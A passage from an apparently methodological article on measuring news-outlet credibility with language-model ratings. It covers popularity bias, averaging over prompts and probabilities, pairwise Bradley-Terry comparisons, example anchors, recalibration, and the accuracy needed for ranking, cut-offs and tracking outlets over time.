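Worse, the bonus raises the coefficients, because its variance is included in the variance between outlets, which is counted as signal. If 100 of the 400 points of outlet variance came from fame and had nothing to do with credibility, the correlation between the ratings and true credibility could not exceed √(300/400) = 0.87, however many prompts the researcher averaged. With twelve prompts, it would be about 0.80. Removing the bonus would improve the ratings but lower their ranking coefficient from 0.86 to 300/364.2 = 0.82.

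Yang and Menczer divided their sites into ten groups by popularity and found no clear link between a group's popularity and how closely its ratings agreed with those of experts. But this check could easily miss a tendency to give popular sites extra points. If a model added 10 points to every site in the most popular group, the order within that group would stay the same, and so would the group's rank correlation with the expert ratings.

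Kishore's method would be more likely to find a bias. He built a preference for long texts into his simulated model scores, which still correlated at 0.88 with human scores and met every usual standard of agreement. He then subtracted the human score from the model score and tested whether the difference grew with length. The difference rose by 0.23 points on a 0 to 5 scale for each standard deviation of length. A credibility researcher could run the same test with popularity, political leaning or age. The analysis should also control for the expert score, so that a difference in spread between model and expert scores isn't mistaken for bias.

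### Averaging over prompts and over probabilities

The best evidence for averaging over prompts comes from Messing's analysis of 4,676 comparisons between chatbot answers. When a single judge scored the answers from 1 to 5, its scores agreed with human votes 67.0 percent of the time. Averaging scores across three judges and five prompts raised agreement to 72.5 percent. This gain combines the effects of more judges and more prompts, and the judges rated answer quality rather than credibility. According to Lin, averaging over formats reduces bias only to the extent that the formats push scores in opposite directions.

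Another method averages over the probabilities that a model assigns to the possible scores. If a model gives an 8 a probability of 60 percent, a 7 a probability of 30 percent and a 6 a probability of 10 percent, the weighted score is

0.6 × 8 + 0.3 × 7 + 0.1 × 6 = 7.5.

Averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each, can separate texts that would otherwise all get the same score. Licht and colleagues found that this usually improved ratings of political texts. But Llama 3.3 70B put so much probability on its first choice that its scores stayed clustered on the same few values. Merdjanovska and colleagues found only a tiny gain when the method was applied to stated confidence.

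Weighting scores by the model's probabilities is harder on a scale from 0 to 100. Licht and colleagues used scores from 1 to 9 because some models write a two-digit number in two steps, each with its own probabilities. Providers of closed models often reveal few or none of these probabilities. Licht and colleagues also cite evidence that letting a model reason before it answers can distort the probabilities, which limits the use of weighting with current reasoning models.

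### Comparing outlets in pairs

Instead of asking for a number, a researcher can ask which of two outlets is more credible. The Bradley-Terry model then turns the answers into scores. If outlets i and j have scores zᵢ and zⱼ, the probability that the model prefers i is

P(i preferred to j) = e^zᵢ / (e^zᵢ + e^zⱼ).

When two outlets' scores differ by 1.1, the higher-scoring outlet is preferred 75 percent of the time. Only the differences matter, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing. The method therefore gives no natural cut-off unless the comparisons include outlets of known quality.

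People often rank texts more reliably by comparing them in pairs than by scoring them one at a time. Licht and colleagues tested whether this is also true of language models, judging the models' results against scores derived from human comparisons. The table shows their results for Qwen 2.5 72B with five examples in the prompt. The direct scores are weighted by probability, and "error" is the root mean squared difference from the human scores.

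| Quality rated | Rank correlation, direct scores | Rank correlation, pairs | Error, direct scores | Error, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear about immigration | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Negativity of campaign advertisements | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Grandstanding in Congress | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.29 | 0.19 |

Direct scores ranked the texts better for all three qualities, but pairwise comparisons gave smaller errors for two of them. The smaller errors may come partly from the standard, since Licht and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model for both the human and the model comparisons. They also report that pairwise comparisons did better than unweighted direct scores, so pairwise comparisons may be worth trying with closed models. In Messing's study, however, averaged direct scores matched human votes more often than averaged pairwise judgments did (72.5 percent compared with 69.6).

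Comparing every pair of the 7,523 sites in Yang and Menczer's study would take about 28 million questions, or twice as many if each pair appeared in both orders. Comparing each site with only 20 others would take about 75,000 questions.

### Example outlets and expert scores

A prompt can include a few outlets with fixed scores, such as one at 20, one at 50 and one at 90. These examples show the model how to use the scale, unlike anchoring vignettes, which the model rates itself. Licht and colleagues found that five example texts improved ranking for most models, especially small ones. For fear about immigration, the rank correlation of Qwen 2.5 7B rose from 0.63 to 0.81.

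The examples didn't always improve the scores themselves. When Llama 3.1 8B rated grandstanding, they raised its rank correlation from 0.57 to 0.61 but also raised its error from 0.16 to 0.39. Choosing examples at particular points on the scale worked no more consistently than choosing them at random. Example outlets might still keep the scale steady when the wording changes, but that needs testing. They could also introduce a new bias if all the highly rated ones were large newspapers.

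Recalibration adjusts the ratings after the model gives them. A researcher uses some outlets to fit a line or curve that converts model ratings to expert ratings, then tests it on other outlets. This can correct ratings that are too high or too close together. But a curve that always rises keeps the outlets in the same order, so it can't correct a preference for famous ones. To correct that, the researcher would have to include fame in the correction.

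Recalibration also can't compensate for weak agreement. Suppose the model's scores and the experts' scores each have a standard deviation of 20 points, and their linear correlation is 0.50. The best linear correction moves a score 40 points below the average to 20 points below it, but the typical error is still 20 × √(1 − 0.50²), or about 17 points. The corrected scores would be right on average, but too imprecise to show whether a particular outlet is above or below 60.

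### What each use requires

Anyone who wants to rank outlets needs scores with a high ranking coefficient and a good rank correlation with experts, both measured on outlets like those to be ranked. The overall level of the scores doesn't affect the ranking, so recalibration is unnecessary.

A cut-off requires accurate absolute scores, especially near the threshold. Suppose an outlet in the invented example would average 65 over all possible wordings and formats, and the cut-off is 60. If the errors follow a normal curve, a rating from a single prompt would fall below the cut-off about 39 percent of the time, and the average of twelve prompts would do so about 30 percent of the time. For an outlet that would average 80, the rates would be about 14 and 2 percent. Averaging helps most with outlets well away from the cut-off, and an operator would still need people to check those close to it.

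The operator should also count wrongly blocked and wrongly accepted outlets separately. When Vaugrante and Hagendorff had models mark exam answers as right or wrong, more detailed prompts barely changed accuracy, but the share of errors in which a model accepted a wrong answer fell from 81 to 52 percent. A more detailed prompt could likewise make a credibility filter block more honest outlets without changing its overall accuracy.

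Comparing two groups' average ratings requires using the same prompts for both. In the invented example, if one study rates left-leaning outlets with one prompt and another rates right-leaning outlets with a different wording and format, the difference between their averages has a standard error of at least 14 points (√200), even with thousands of outlets. Messing found the same problem in the chatbot comparisons. With 2,000 comparisons, 95 percent confidence intervals based on one judge and one prompt contained the average over all judges and prompts only 78 percent of the time. More data had narrowed the intervals without moving them closer to that average. Using the same prompts removes any effect that shifts both groups' ratings equally, but the researcher still has to check that no wording favours one group.

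Tracking an outlet over time is the most demanding use. A fixed model's ratings can't reflect changes in an outlet's journalism if the model is given only the outlet's name. A newer model's ratings may reflect those changes, but the model may also use the scale differently. One solution is to give a fixed model the outlet's current articles each time, with the same prompts. If the residual in the invented example came entirely from variation between runs, the difference between two single ratings would have a standard deviation of 10 points, and a drop of less than about 20 points could easily be chance. If each rating were instead the average from the same twelve prompts, a drop of 6 points would be unlikely to be chance. If the provider retires the model, the researcher should have the old and new models rate the same articles before switching, and include outlets that experts say haven't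 changed.
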